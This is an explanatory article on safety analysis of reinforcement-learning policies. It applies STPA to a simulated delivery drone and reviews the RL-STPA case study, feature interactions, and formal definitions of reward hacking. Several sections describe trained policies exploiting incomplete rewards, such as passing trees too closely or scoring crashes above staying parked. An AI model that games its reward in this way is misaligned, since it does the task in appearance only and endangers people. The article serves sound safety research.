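# Finding failures in trained policies that come from combined learned features or incomplete reward functions

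## Loss scenarios, learned features and insufficient rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts to score higher. Engineers use it where a good control rule is hard to write by hand, for instance to fly a drone or drive a car. A trained program can pass its ordinary evaluation and still cause harm in use, sometimes because the score left out something people care about, and sometimes because behaviours that work well separately fail when a situation calls for both at once. Finding such failures before an accident takes ideas from both machine learning and safety engineering, which has its own vocabulary for how harm comes about.

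### Reinforcement learning in brief

The standard description has an agent, which selects actions, and an environment, which is everything the agent acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation. For a drone, this might be its position and distance measurements from a laser scanner. The agent's policy turns the observation into an action, such as a change in rotor speed. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward, a single number. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that control theorists call the agent the controller and the environment the plant.

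Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from the present step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so a faster route to the goal scores higher. The discount also limits how far ahead consequences count. In Murphy's example, each step lasts a tenth of a second and γ is 0.95, so the effective horizon is about two seconds. A penalty for a collision ten seconds away would then count for about 0.6 per cent of its undiscounted value (0.95 to the power of 100).

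In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a large set of numerical parameters arranged in layers. To produce the trained policy, the training algorithm runs the policy many times, usually in simulation, and adjusts its parameters to increase the average return.

Engineers write the training reward and build the simulator, but the policy learns its own rule through training. The true objective, which is what the designers and the people affected want from the system, influences training only as far as the reward and the simulator reflect it. Training also optimises the average return over many flights. Suppose that a risky manoeuvre gains 1 point on every flight but causes a crash that loses 500 points on one flight in 1,000. The manoeuvre raises the average return by half a point, so training will favour it even if the designers consider that crash rate unacceptable.

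### From loss to loss scenario

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out in advance how a system could cause harm. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain it step by step in the *STPA Handbook*. STPA treats safety as a control problem, because accidents also happen when every component meets its specification. Older methods, such as fault tree analysis, explain accidents by component failure.

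The Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999, is one of Leveson and Thomas's examples. Its software had to switch off the descent engines at touchdown, which sensitive sensors in the legs were meant to detect. Those sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

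An STPA analyst starts from the harm and works backward. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes how to do this for machine-learning systems, deriving safety requirements from losses and then identifying the controllers that must enforce them. These controllers can include staff training, human oversight and regulation. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), analysts have recently begun to apply the method to frontier AI systems too. The automatic doors of a commuter train illustrate how it works.

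The first item is the loss, an outcome that the stakeholders will not accept. Here it is injury to a passenger.

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions. Examples are train doors closing on a person in the doorway and doors being open while the train is moving. Neither hurts someone every time. For example, a carriage moving with its doors open may be empty. A hazard must also be something the designers can prevent, which rules out a crowded platform or bad weather.

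The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram that shows what each controller commands and what feedback it receives. Each controller has a control algorithm, its rule for selecting commands, and a process model, its representation of what it controls. From the diagram, the analyst lists the unsafe control actions, which lead to a hazard in a particular context when they are taken, omitted or mistimed. There are four kinds of unsafe control action.

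| Kind of unsafe control action | What the door controller does |
|---|---|
| Missing | Does not reopen the doors while someone stands between them |
| Given in the wrong context | Opens the doors while the train is moving |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Closes the doors before the passengers have finished getting off |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | Stops opening the doors halfway during an evacuation |

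Every entry needs its context, because opening the doors is the right action at a platform. Leveson and Thomas hold that the four kinds can be proved complete. An action with the wrong strength or direction counts as the second kind.

The analysis ends with loss scenarios, which explain what causes an unsafe control action and how it leads to a hazard. The repair depends on the cause. If the controller closes the doors on a passenger, its process model may show a clear doorway because a sensor has failed, because the signal arrives late, or because the designers never fitted a sensor that covers that spot. Or the process model may be correct, but the control algorithm closes the doors at the scheduled second regardless. Leveson and Thomas also ask analysts to consider correct commands that the machinery does not carry out, such as an order to open the doors when the motor is jammed.

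*Safety Analysis and Design Improvement* (2025), a thesis on plans for the Tokaido Shinkansen, a Japanese high-speed line, describes such scenarios. A passenger can be standing undetected between the train doors and the platform doors at departure even if no part of the system has failed.

STPA is a worst-case method, so an analyst keeps an unsafe control action on the list even if it is improbable or a safeguard exists. Reinforcement learning optimises average return, so a behaviour on that list can still earn a high score in training.

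### Why the last step is hard for a trained policy

Most of this chain carries over easily to a trained policy. Losses and hazards concern the drone or the train, whatever controls it, and an unsafe control action is behaviour that an observer can record. A loss scenario is harder to write because it has to explain why the unsafe control action occurs.

When a controller receives correct information but still acts unsafely, the standard question in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) is why the controller would make that decision. The quick way to answer is to ask experts who know the controller, which took under 15 minutes in one real project. The thorough way is to examine each part of a general controller model, including its responsibilities, control algorithm, process model, internal modes and any conflicting inputs. For the Mars Polar Lander, this questioning reveals a missing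 requirement that the software must not cut the engines without an active landing indication. An engineer can find that gap in the specification or the code and close it by adding a condition.

Both routes mostly fail with a neural network. The experts can explain the reward and the simulator, but they did not write the control rule, so they cannot say why it has the form it does. The network's parameters encode the control algorithm, but not as readable rules such as "keep the doors shut while the train moves". If the network contains something like a process model, it is unlabelled.

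In *RL-STPA*, an adaptation of STPA to trained policies, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore look for loss scenarios by experiment instead of analysing the control structure. They run the policy many times with perturbations, which are deliberate changes to its sensors, actuators or surroundings, and look for conditions that correlate with unsafe behaviour. This first gives them only correlations, for example that the policy fails more often in strong wind. Several different faults could produce the same correlation.

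### Two causes that lie in the training

An insufficient reward function is a training reward that scores some unsafe behaviour at least as high as a safe alternative. Suppose a delivery drone earns points for reaching its target quickly and loses none for passing close to people. A flight that passes close to a bystander then scores higher than a slower flight that keeps clear.

The drone in this example has learned its task well, as the reward defines it. Longer training on the same reward will tend to make the drone repeat the close pass more reliably, and an evaluation that uses the same reward will score this as a success. A policy can also learn an unsafe route when a safe one earns the same reward, because chance then determines which one it learns.

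The other cause is an interaction between features inside the network. A learned feature is a pattern in the input that the network came to represent during training without anyone specifying it. A driving policy might develop one feature that responds to wet road surfaces and another that responds to stationary vehicles. In a feature interaction, the effect of one learned feature on the action depends on another, so nobody can predict their joint effect from each alone. Suppose the policy slows down correctly on an empty wet road and brakes correctly for a stopped vehicle on a dry one. When a vehicle has stopped on a wet road, the wet-road feature weakens the response to the stationary-vehicle feature, and the car brakes too gently.

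A little arithmetic makes the definition precise. Write a(w, v) for the braking force as a percentage of the maximum, where w is 1 on a wet road and v is 1 when a stopped vehicle is ahead. Suppose that tests give a(0,0) = 0, a(1,0) = 10 and a(0,1) = 60. If the two effects simply added up, the force with both present would be 70. Suppose that it turns out to be 30. The size of the interaction is

a(1,1) − a(1,0) − a(0,1) + a(0,0) = 30 − 10 − 60 + 0 = −40.

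Testing one condition at a time could not have produced the figure of 30. An interaction is a problem only when the joint action is unsafe, since a good driver also brakes differently for an obstacle when the road is wet. The calculation also concerns conditions on the road, which a tester can set. The braking figures alone do not show whether the network represents these conditions as two features, one feature, or many entangled ones.

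### What "emergent" means here

Senczyszyn and colleagues discuss both causes as emergent behaviour. The term comes from systems theory, where Leveson and Thomas use it for properties that arise from how parts interact. An emergent failure in this sense can't be seen in any part examined alone, though someone who studies the parts together may be able to predict it.

Leveson and Thomas give an everyday example. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Customers drove the cars onto a ferry and switched off their engines, so the ferry's movement triggered the device. The cars would not start on arrival, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks came. The device, the cars and the ferry would each have passed a separate test.

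Feature interactions match this definition closely, but insufficient rewards match it only in part. Each term in the drone's reward is sensible, and the harm appears when a policy maximises their sum in a place where people are walking. However, someone who compares the reward function with a list of hazards may notice before any flight that it omits distance to people.

### Conditions that training never covered

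A policy can also fail because it meets a condition that was absent from its training. A drone that has practised only in still air may hit a tree in a gale. This can happen even if its reward ranks every behaviour correctly, with a heavy penalty for collisions, and its learned features do not interact badly. Senczyszyn and colleagues call this problem distributional shift and list it separately from emergent behaviour.

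An insufficient reward is, in principle, fairly easy to distinguish from a gap in training coverage, because it can cause harm in conditions that training covered well, while the score stays high. Feature interactions are harder to distinguish from coverage gaps. For example, training may have included wet roads and stopped vehicles but never both together. A failure on that combination reflects a gap in coverage and possibly an interaction as well. Adding the combination to training may fix the failure without revealing whether an interaction was involved.

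### The claim

In April 2026, Senczyszyn and colleagues claimed that repeatedly testing and improving a policy can identify both loss scenarios that arise from interactions of learned features and those that arise from insufficient reward functions. They list this as one advantage of their method, which they illustrate on a simulated delivery drone.

The strength of the claim depends on what "identify" means. It could mean only that testing turns up failures, some of which have these causes, or it could mean that testing also shows which cause is at work in a given failure. The vocabulary of STPA supports the stronger reading, since a loss scenario includes the causes by definition, and a record of crashes in strong wind is not yet a loss scenario. Senczyszyn and colleagues concede that they can find statistical correlations between conditions and failures, but that causal understanding of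 the network's decisions remains limited. This makes the policy harder to repair, because engineers need to know whether to rewrite a faulty reward or add training conditions to fill a gap in coverage. The same list of failed flights may be compatible with either cause.

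## The whole procedure on a delivery drone

The evidence for the claim is a single case study. Senczyszyn and colleagues applied RL-STPA to a simulated delivery drone, from listing losses to planning retraining. The drone has to fly towards a target, avoid trees and land. It is modelled on the Crazyflie, a palm-sized open-source quadcopter. According to Bitcraze's *Crazyflie 2.0 Datasheet*, the aircraft weighs 27 grams and should carry no more than 15 grams, so the simulated mission represents deliveries that a larger drone would make.

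RL-STPA keeps the hazards and unsafe control actions of ordinary STPA. It adds subtasks, perturbation tests and a return to training.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Define losses, hazards and constraints | The mission and the outcomes that stakeholders will not accept | Hazards, and limits that a tester can measure |
| Split the mission into subtasks | The order of events and the knowledge of domain experts | Phases with their own starting points and goals |
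| Train on the whole task | The simulator and the training reward | One policy for the full mission |
| Evaluate each subtask | The policy and a starting position | Baseline success rates and flight paths |
| List unsafe control actions | The subtasks and the four STPA kinds | Ways in which each subtask can lead to a hazard |
| Perturb | The policy and a grid of disturbances | Conditions under which the policy fails |
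| Derive requirements | The failures and the constraints | Limits on use, and changes to make in training |
| Retrain and repeat | A new reward or new training conditions | A new policy, which goes back to the subtask tests |

### Setting a limit

The analyst turns each hazard into a constraint on the drone. Most of the published results concern one hazard, flying too close to an obstacle, for which the constraint is a minimum separation of 0.25 metres. A laser scanner on the drone measures the distance to the obstacle, so a program can check the constraint throughout every run.

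This constraint is stricter than a rule against crashing, because a drone that passes 10 centimetres from a tree breaks it even if the drone arrives undamaged.

### Splitting the mission

Ordinary STPA attaches unsafe control actions to commands, such as an order to open the doors. A policy that learned the whole mission turns sensor readings into flight commands, with no separate command for avoiding a tree. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues present subtasks as the solution in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a set of slides from September 2025, seven months before the paper. The US Army funded the work as part of a project on testing machine learning for armaments.

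The analyst divides the mission into phases and treats each phase as a control action. The analyst can then consider how the drone might omit obstacle avoidance, do it needlessly or do it too late. Senczyszyn and colleagues identify three subtasks in the drone's mission and focus on obstacle avoidance in their results. They divide the mission by hand, so a phase that nobody thinks of gets no tests of its own, and they list the manual division as a limitation.

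One policy flies the whole mission, so the division exists only in the analysis. In *Autonomous Quadrotor Landing using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Polvara, Patacchiola and colleagues (2017) built the division into the controller, using one network to find the landing marker and another to handle the descent. They had tried a single network for both jobs, but it did not converge to a stable policy.

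A mission can go badly even if the policy for each subtask does well on its own. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which good subtask results guarantee a good mission. Each subtask has a set of entry states, a set of exit states, a time limit, and a minimum probability that its policy gets from any entry state to an exit state in time. The guarantee for the whole task requires every state in which one subtask can end to be a valid entry state for the next. If three subtasks in a row each succeed with probability at least 0.95 from every entry state, the mission succeeds with probability at least 0.95³, or about 0.86. To guarantee 0.95 for the mission, each subtask would need about 0.983.

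In the drone study, every obstacle-avoidance run starts at a fixed distance from the tree, with the target at the same distance on the far side. On a full mission, the drone's speed and tilt at that starting point would depend on the previous phase. If it arrives fast and leaning towards the tree, it may have less room to turn than in any of the test runs. A perfect score from the fixed start is therefore weak evidence about the mission until someone checks how the earlier phase ends. Testers could record the drone's state at the end of that phase during full missions and start the subtask runs from the recorded states.

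### Training with a borrowed reward

Senczyszyn and colleagues trained the policy for 20 million simulator steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This widely used algorithm repeatedly runs the current policy and raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. It also discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. With the setting used here, making a good action more than 20 per cent more likely in one update doesn't improve the training objective any further.

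They derived the training reward from two earlier papers on drone landing. Jiang and Song (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Strategy for UAV Autonomous Landing on a Platform*, use a score φ that rises as the drone approaches the pad and slows down:

φ = −100 × (distance to pad) − 10 × (speed) − (size of steering command) + (landing bonus)

The landing bonus is largest when the drone touches down without steering. The reward at each step is the change in the score, r_t = φ_t − φ_{t−1}. When the rewards of a whole flight are added up, everything except the two ends cancels:

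r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T = φ_T − φ_0

Two flights with the same start and landing therefore earn the same total, even if one passes a tree at two metres and the other at five centimetres. Discounting then favours the flight that makes progress earlier, which will often be the one on the shorter path close to the tree.

The missing obstacle term did no harm in Jiang and Song's simulation, which contained a drone, a landing pad and no obstacles. It becomes a problem when someone reuses the reward in a place with trees. In the other landing paper, Polvara and colleagues' 2017 system gave the drone a positive reward for triggering the next stage inside a target area and a negative one for triggering it outside. That reward has no term for obstacles either.

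### Success in wind and among trees

The slides list four types of perturbation: hiding part of the observation, adding noise to sensors and actions, changing the surroundings, and delaying the inputs. The published drone trials changed the surroundings. Senczyszyn and colleagues varied the wind with a single tree in the way, then tested a cluster of three trees in still air. They ran each condition 20 times.

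| Obstacle | Wind (m/s) | Successful runs | Did the drone keep 0.25 m away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | 0 | 20 of 20 (100%) | No |
| One tree | 2.25 | 20 of 20 (100%) | No report |
| One tree | 4.5 | 19 of 20 (95%) | No report |
| One tree | 9 | 11 of 20 (55%) | No, according to the slides |
| One tree | 18 | 8 of 20 (40%) | No report |
| Three trees | 0 | 18 of 20 (90%) | No, several violations |

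Each rate is only a rough estimate because it comes from 20 runs, and the difference between 100 and 95 per cent is a single run. The drop from 19 successes at 4.5 m/s to 11 at 9 m/s is much harder to attribute to chance.

The result at 18 m/s is also hard to interpret because the drone weighs only 27 grams. It's possible that no controller could keep it on course in a gale of about 65 kilometres an hour. Senczyszyn and colleagues do not compare the policy with a conventional controller in the same conditions, so it's unclear how many of the 12 failures a better policy would have avoided.

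### The unsafe control actions

The list for obstacle avoidance has one entry for each STPA kind:

- UCA-1: the policy does not avoid an obstacle that the drone is approaching.
- UCA-2: the policy makes an avoidance manoeuvre when there is no obstacle.
- UCA-3: the policy starts to avoid the obstacle too late.
- UCA-4: the policy avoids the obstacle too weakly to keep a safe distance.

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures among three trees, and most of those in the 9 m/s wind, to UCA-4. In the wind, they saw manoeuvres that were too strong as well as too weak. UCA-4 as worded covers only the weak ones, so the list needs another entry. The difference could affect the repair, because a drone that always manoeuvres too weakly might need a stronger penalty for closeness, whereas one that errs in both directions may be misjudging the wind.

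UCA-4 describes what the drone did, but the flight paths are consistent with several explanations. The policy may never have learned to correct for wind, it may misread its scanner when the drone tilts, or the motors may lack the power for the manoeuvre.

Polvara and colleagues give an example of a fuller diagnosis. Their drone moved into position above the marker, then drifted sideways without triggering the landing. They checked the network's estimates of the reward each action would bring. The maximum possible was 1.0, and the estimate for landing was correct, but the estimates for sideways moves had grown to 2.0. The reward favoured landing, but the learning algorithm had overrated the alternatives, so they changed the algorithm. An engineer who saw only the flight path might have rewritten the reward instead.

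### How a perfect success rate hid a hazard

With one tree and no wind, the drone reached its target in all 20 runs, but Senczyszyn and colleagues report that it also violated the minimum separation in this condition. A test that recorded only arrivals would have missed this failure.

They add that the violation did not lead to a loss scenario, which is hard to reconcile with their definitions. UCA-4 is a failure to avoid an obstacle by a safe distance, which happened here, and they state that an analyst should assume that any unsafe control action leads to its hazard. By that rule, the baseline flights belong on the list of failures.

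A tester can avoid this problem by recording separately, for each run, whether the drone completed the task, how close it came to breaking each safety limit, and how much reward it earned. Suppose three test flights give these results.

| Flight | Reached target | Closest distance to tree | Training return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.10 m | 95 |
| B | Yes | 0.40 m | 92 |
| C | No | 0.40 m | 40 |

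A and B count equally toward the success rate, and A has the highest return. Only the distance shows that A was the dangerous flight. C failed its mission but did not violate the limit, so grouping it with a near miss would also be misleading.

The return helps explain the violation. Flight A broke the limit and still earned the highest return, so the reward is the most likely cause. If A had earned very little, training would already have discouraged the close pass, and the engineers would need to ask why the policy made it anyway. Adding all three records into one score would lose this information, because a fast arrival could offset a near miss.

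The distance itself is more useful than a record of whether the drone broke the rule. A drone that passes at 0.24 metres and one that passes at 0.02 both break it, but the engineers would want to know about the second flight at once. In their subtask evaluation, Senczyszyn and colleagues used a separate penalty that grows the further the drone comes inside the limit, but they report the results mainly as success rates.

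### Limits on use and changes to training

Test results can lead engineers to restrict where the policy may fly, change its training, or both. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with obstacles of constant size and wind up to 4.5 m/s.

The data do not support this conclusion. One of the 20 flights at 4.5 m/s failed. The drone also broke the separation limit in still air, so the policy did not meet the original constraint even under baseline conditions. The proposed operating limit makes sense only if success means reaching the target.

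For a drone with wider uses, they propose two changes to training. The first is a curriculum, which makes training harder in stages. After the initial training, the drone practises for 3 million steps at each of the four windy levels from the tests, adding 12 million steps to the original 20 million. The second change adds a penalty to the reward for coming too close to an obstacle.

The paper contains no results for the retrained drone. Senczyszyn and colleagues cite lack of space and leave them for future work. Their earlier slides report that the success rate rose from 55 to 95 per cent after they introduced wind into training. The slides give no separation figure, so the retrained drone may have learned to hold its course in wind while still passing trees too closely.

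The slides also differ from the paper in two places. They give the 55 per cent success rate for heavy wind, but the paper gives it for medium wind and reports 40 per cent for heavy wind. They also state that the drone maintained the minimum separation in the baseline condition, where the paper reports a violation. The two documents may describe different training runs, or one of them may contain an error. The baseline discrepancy matters more because the hidden hazard is the study's best evidence about the reward, and that evidence is lost if the slides are right.

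Training with disturbances does not always help. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CrazyFlie 2.X Quadrotor* (2023) trained a controller for the same family of drones while pushing the drone along different axes to imitate wind. This had no significant effect on robustness, since the controller already coped well with disturbances. The delivery drone lacked that robustness at 9 m/s, so it had more to gain. Still, its rise from 55 to 95 per cent could be due partly to longer training rather than to the wind. A fair comparison would give another copy of the policy the same number of extra steps in still air.

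### What the drone study supports

The study partly supports the claim about insufficient rewards. Testers measured separation, which the reward sources had left out, found that the drone violated this requirement while completing its task, and proposed a new reward term. Repeated testing should expose missing safety requirements in this way. The support is only partial because the slides contradict the finding and no published result shows that the new term increased the separation.

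The study does not demonstrate a feature interaction. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures in wind to a lack of environmental perturbations in training, which is a gap in coverage. The tree cluster was also a new type of obstacle for the policy. The researchers do not examine what features the network had learned, and they report no trial with both the tree cluster and wind.

The cluster lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points and the 9 m/s wind lowered it by 45. If the two effects simply added up, the drone would have succeeded in about 45 per cent of runs in a trial with both. A much lower figure would suggest that each makes the other's effect worse. However, a proper factorial test would need many more runs, and the result would still concern conditions outside the network.

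Even the wind trial with one tree combines two demands, since the drone has to steer around the trunk and correct for the wind at the same time. To separate them, a tester would need to fly the same route in the same wind without the tree, and the published results include no such flight. If the drone still failed in nearly half the runs, the problem would be flying in wind, but if it flew well, the combination would be the more likely cause.

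In related work, the same team did test drone-landing policies under combined disturbances of the environment and the sensors (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*). Without suitable training, failure rates increased by up to 60 per cent under these combinations. This is a good reason to test combinations, but it does not show that the disturbances interact, because two disturbances that each cause some failures will usually cause more together.

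### Analysing the controls around a policy

Ordinary STPA can still be useful when nobody understands the policy. In July 2023, US Air Force testers began flying the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the analysis done before the flight tests. Bowers and Thomas assumed the network could do anything at any time, and asked whether the surrounding safeguards could handle whatever it did.

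They found several gaps. The aircraft's software limited the size of each command but could not block an unsafe combination of individually acceptable commands. It also kept no history, so it could not stop a series of commands that made the aircraft oscillate more and more. The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the network was doing, and the "autonomy mode" display did not always mean that the network was in control.

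None of these findings required subtasks or an explanation of the network's choices. Senczyszyn and colleagues argue in their slides that STPA is not sufficient for reinforcement learning, and this is fair if the aim is to improve the policy. Bowers and Thomas aimed instead to keep a flight test safe whatever the policy did. A project that plans to deploy a learned controller needs both kinds of analysis.

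### Using an agent to search for loss scenarios

A method with a confusingly similar name, STPA-RL, uses reinforcement learning for safety analysis. Chang, Kwon and Kwon (2024) developed it to automate the last step of ordinary STPA, in which analysts usually write loss scenarios by hand. They trained an agent to operate a model of a platform screen door, the sliding barrier between a station platform and the track, and recorded the paths by which the agent still reached a hazard.

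The model has four door positions, three train states (stopped, ready to depart and moving), and an obstacle that is present or absent, which makes 24 states. With two commands, open and close, there are 48 combinations of state and action, half of them hazardous. The agent earns a point for a safe command and receives a penalty for an unsafe one, which leads to a hazard.

Chang, Kwon and Kwon trained the agent for 1,000 episodes with advantage actor-critic (A2C), an algorithm in which one network selects actions and another estimates how much reward will follow. They then simulated another 1,000 episodes. The trained agent samples its commands from learned probabilities that favour the safe ones, so it still makes some unsafe choices. For each unsafe choice, the program stores the sequence of states and actions that preceded it.

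The analysis produced 38 loss scenarios from four hazards and 11 unsafe control actions. The most frequent hazard, a door that does not close as the train prepares to depart, accounted for 38 per cent of the total. Counting the possible states would have led to a different priority, because under the model's rules, closing the door on a person or object makes up half of the 24 hazardous combinations and failing to close it before departure only a sixth.

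These frequencies describe how one agent behaved in one small model. They are not failure rates for a real door, whose controller does not choose commands at random. Like the drone's flight paths, the scenarios record the steps that led to a hazard, but an analyst still has to find out why the controller would take the unsafe step.

One of the paths does point to a cause, which is the agent's reward. The agent earns a point for opening the door whenever the sensor detects an obstacle, even if the train is moving, although opening the door while the train is moving is one of the four hazards. In scenario LS04, the agent starts to open the door beside a moving train because of an obstacle, and the model counts this as safe. The obstacle then disappears, the agent repeats the command, and only this repetition counts as a loss. Chang, Kwon and Kwon attribute the scenario to two unsafe control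 actions and do not trace it to the reward. Comparing the reward rule with the list of hazards would have revealed the conflict before training.

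## Checking what the reward function leaves out

A reward function is often only a few lines of arithmetic, so engineers can examine it before training a policy on it. A reward that matches the designers' wishes in every case is almost impossible to write, so the useful check is for mismatches that could hurt someone.

### Proxy rewards and hackable pairs

R_true is a hypothetical reward function that fully captures the true objective. Nobody can write such a function for a task like driving, but it helps to define what can go wrong. In practice, the policy is trained on a proxy reward, R_proxy. For any policy π, J_true(π) and J_proxy(π) are its average returns under R_true and R_proxy. Training optimizes the policy for a higher J_proxy, although the designers want a higher J_true.

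Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor results by the true objective. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if the policies under consideration include some π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

The training reward and the true reward are a hackable pair if there are two policies, π and π′, where switching from π to π′ would raise the training score but make the real result worse. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising the training score can never make the real result worse.

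The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the training reward gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 and cleaning both other rooms scores 0, although the owner values these results at 1 and 2. This reversal makes the training reward hackable with respect to the owner's values. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no such reversal can occur, because the kitchen is worth no more than either rewarded room. Roughly, an omission is harmless if everything omitted, taken together, matters less than any single thing included. A delivery drone's reward that omits injury to bystanders falls far short of this condition.

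Even the harmless omission becomes a problem once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic one day in ten, and nothing else, averages 0.1 under both functions. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two functions rank these robots in opposite order. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, if every randomised policy is allowed, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same score.

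A policy's average return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. When two reward functions assign different rewards, some change in behaviour will almost always raise the return under one and lower it under the other. This can happen even among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy reward.

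For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this result, which fails if the visit frequencies of all the policies lie on a single line. The finite result offers little reassurance in practice, because training can adjust a neural network's behaviour continuously.

A reward function can be insufficient without being hackable in this sense. The definition requires a strict disagreement, so a reward that gives equal scores to a wide pass and a close pass of the same tree does not meet it.

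The definition is very broad in other respects. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict a standard, because it counts good behaviours that training would never find, and a hackable reward may never lead to hacking in practice. Almost every training reward is hackable, so engineers need to know which disagreements matter. One way to narrow the question is to compare only the policy that training produces with a reference policy, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does in one of its proofs.

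### A correlation that breaks during training

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) also define reward hacking relative to a reference policy. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it matches the true objective over the behaviour they have in mind, such as ordinary human driving. A reward function therefore counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is above 0 across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true return than the reference policy.

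If a careful pilot always flies a drone well clear of trees, higher speed means earlier delivery and no extra danger, so speed correlates with the true objective on those flights. A policy trained to maximise speed may fly close to the trunks, where the pilot never flew and where speed makes a collision more likely. Laidlaw and colleagues found that correlations broke down in this way in simulations that included traffic, blood glucose and epidemic control.

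They also derive a bound on the damage. It measures the gain in each return over the reference policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions has moved from the reference policy's. It is 0 if the two mixes are identical, and 1 if the situations the new policy meets are, on average, twice as common as under the reference policy. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² rises to 4 with the same proxy gain, the bound falls to −0.25, so the true return may have dropped. The bound applies only if the new policy stays within situations that the reference policy sometimes enters.

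This definition sets a more practical standard, but the result depends on the reference policy. A policy that does better than a reckless driver isn't hacking its reward by this standard, even if it's still dangerous. The definition also shows the risk of checking a reward only against records of normal operation. Speed would look like a good proxy in the careful pilot's flight logs because they contain no close passes. To find where speed fails as a proxy, someone has to write down a flight that the pilot would never make.

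### Eight checks

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for reward functions, several of which involve scoring imagined trips. It applies them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading conferences and journals, and examines 10 of these in detail, usually with help from the original researchers.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
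|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of doing the task as well as for results |
| Preference ordering | A worse trip scores higher than a trip that people agree is better |
| Indifference point | The reward favours taking risks that people would refuse |
| Learnable loophole | The trained policy has a bad habit that raises its return |
| Missing attribute | An outcome that matters has no term in the reward |
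| Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers adjusted the reward until their policy behaved well |
| Incomplete description | The published account omits the reward, discount factor, step length or ending conditions |

Knox and colleagues treat failure on any of the first four checks as a fault in the reward and failure on the others as a warning. The loophole check requires observing a trained policy, but engineers can do most of the others with the reward formula and a calculator.

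### Missing attributes

Outcomes that a reward function does not measure have no effect on the return. An engineer can start looking for omissions in the list of hazards from STPA. For each hazard, the engineer writes two trajectories that differ only in whether the hazard occurs, then calculates the return of each. If the returns are equal, the reward function lacks a term for that hazard.

Senczyszyn and colleagues list three hazards for the delivery drone: coming too close to an obstacle, failing to reach the target, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. Jiang and Song's landing reward has a distance term that covers reaching the target, and its speed and steering terms have some bearing on excessive manoeuvres, but it has no term for separation from obstacles.

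For driving, Knox and colleagues give a longer list that includes progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. Reward functions often omit passenger comfort. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) lists nine publications that leave it out entirely. Such a reward gives a policy no incentive to avoid harsh acceleration that saves time.

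Adding terms to a reward function can cause it to count the same outcome twice. For example, a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs penalizes damage to the car twice, which makes it harder to see how much each outcome counts. The repair-cost term also covers ordinary wear, so deleting it would leave wear unpenalized. Knox and colleagues suggest separating the overlapping part and counting it once.

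### Which of two trips scores higher

People find it hard to score car trips consistently, but they can often tell immediately which of two trips is better, and the reward function should rank them the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They presumed that any appropriate group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car.

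Nine of the 10 reward functions that Knox and colleagues studied in detail allowed this calculation, and 7 of the 9 scored the crash higher. One was the reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. As they print it, the function gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A car that crashes after 500 metres therefore scores about 500 points, while a parked car scores 0.

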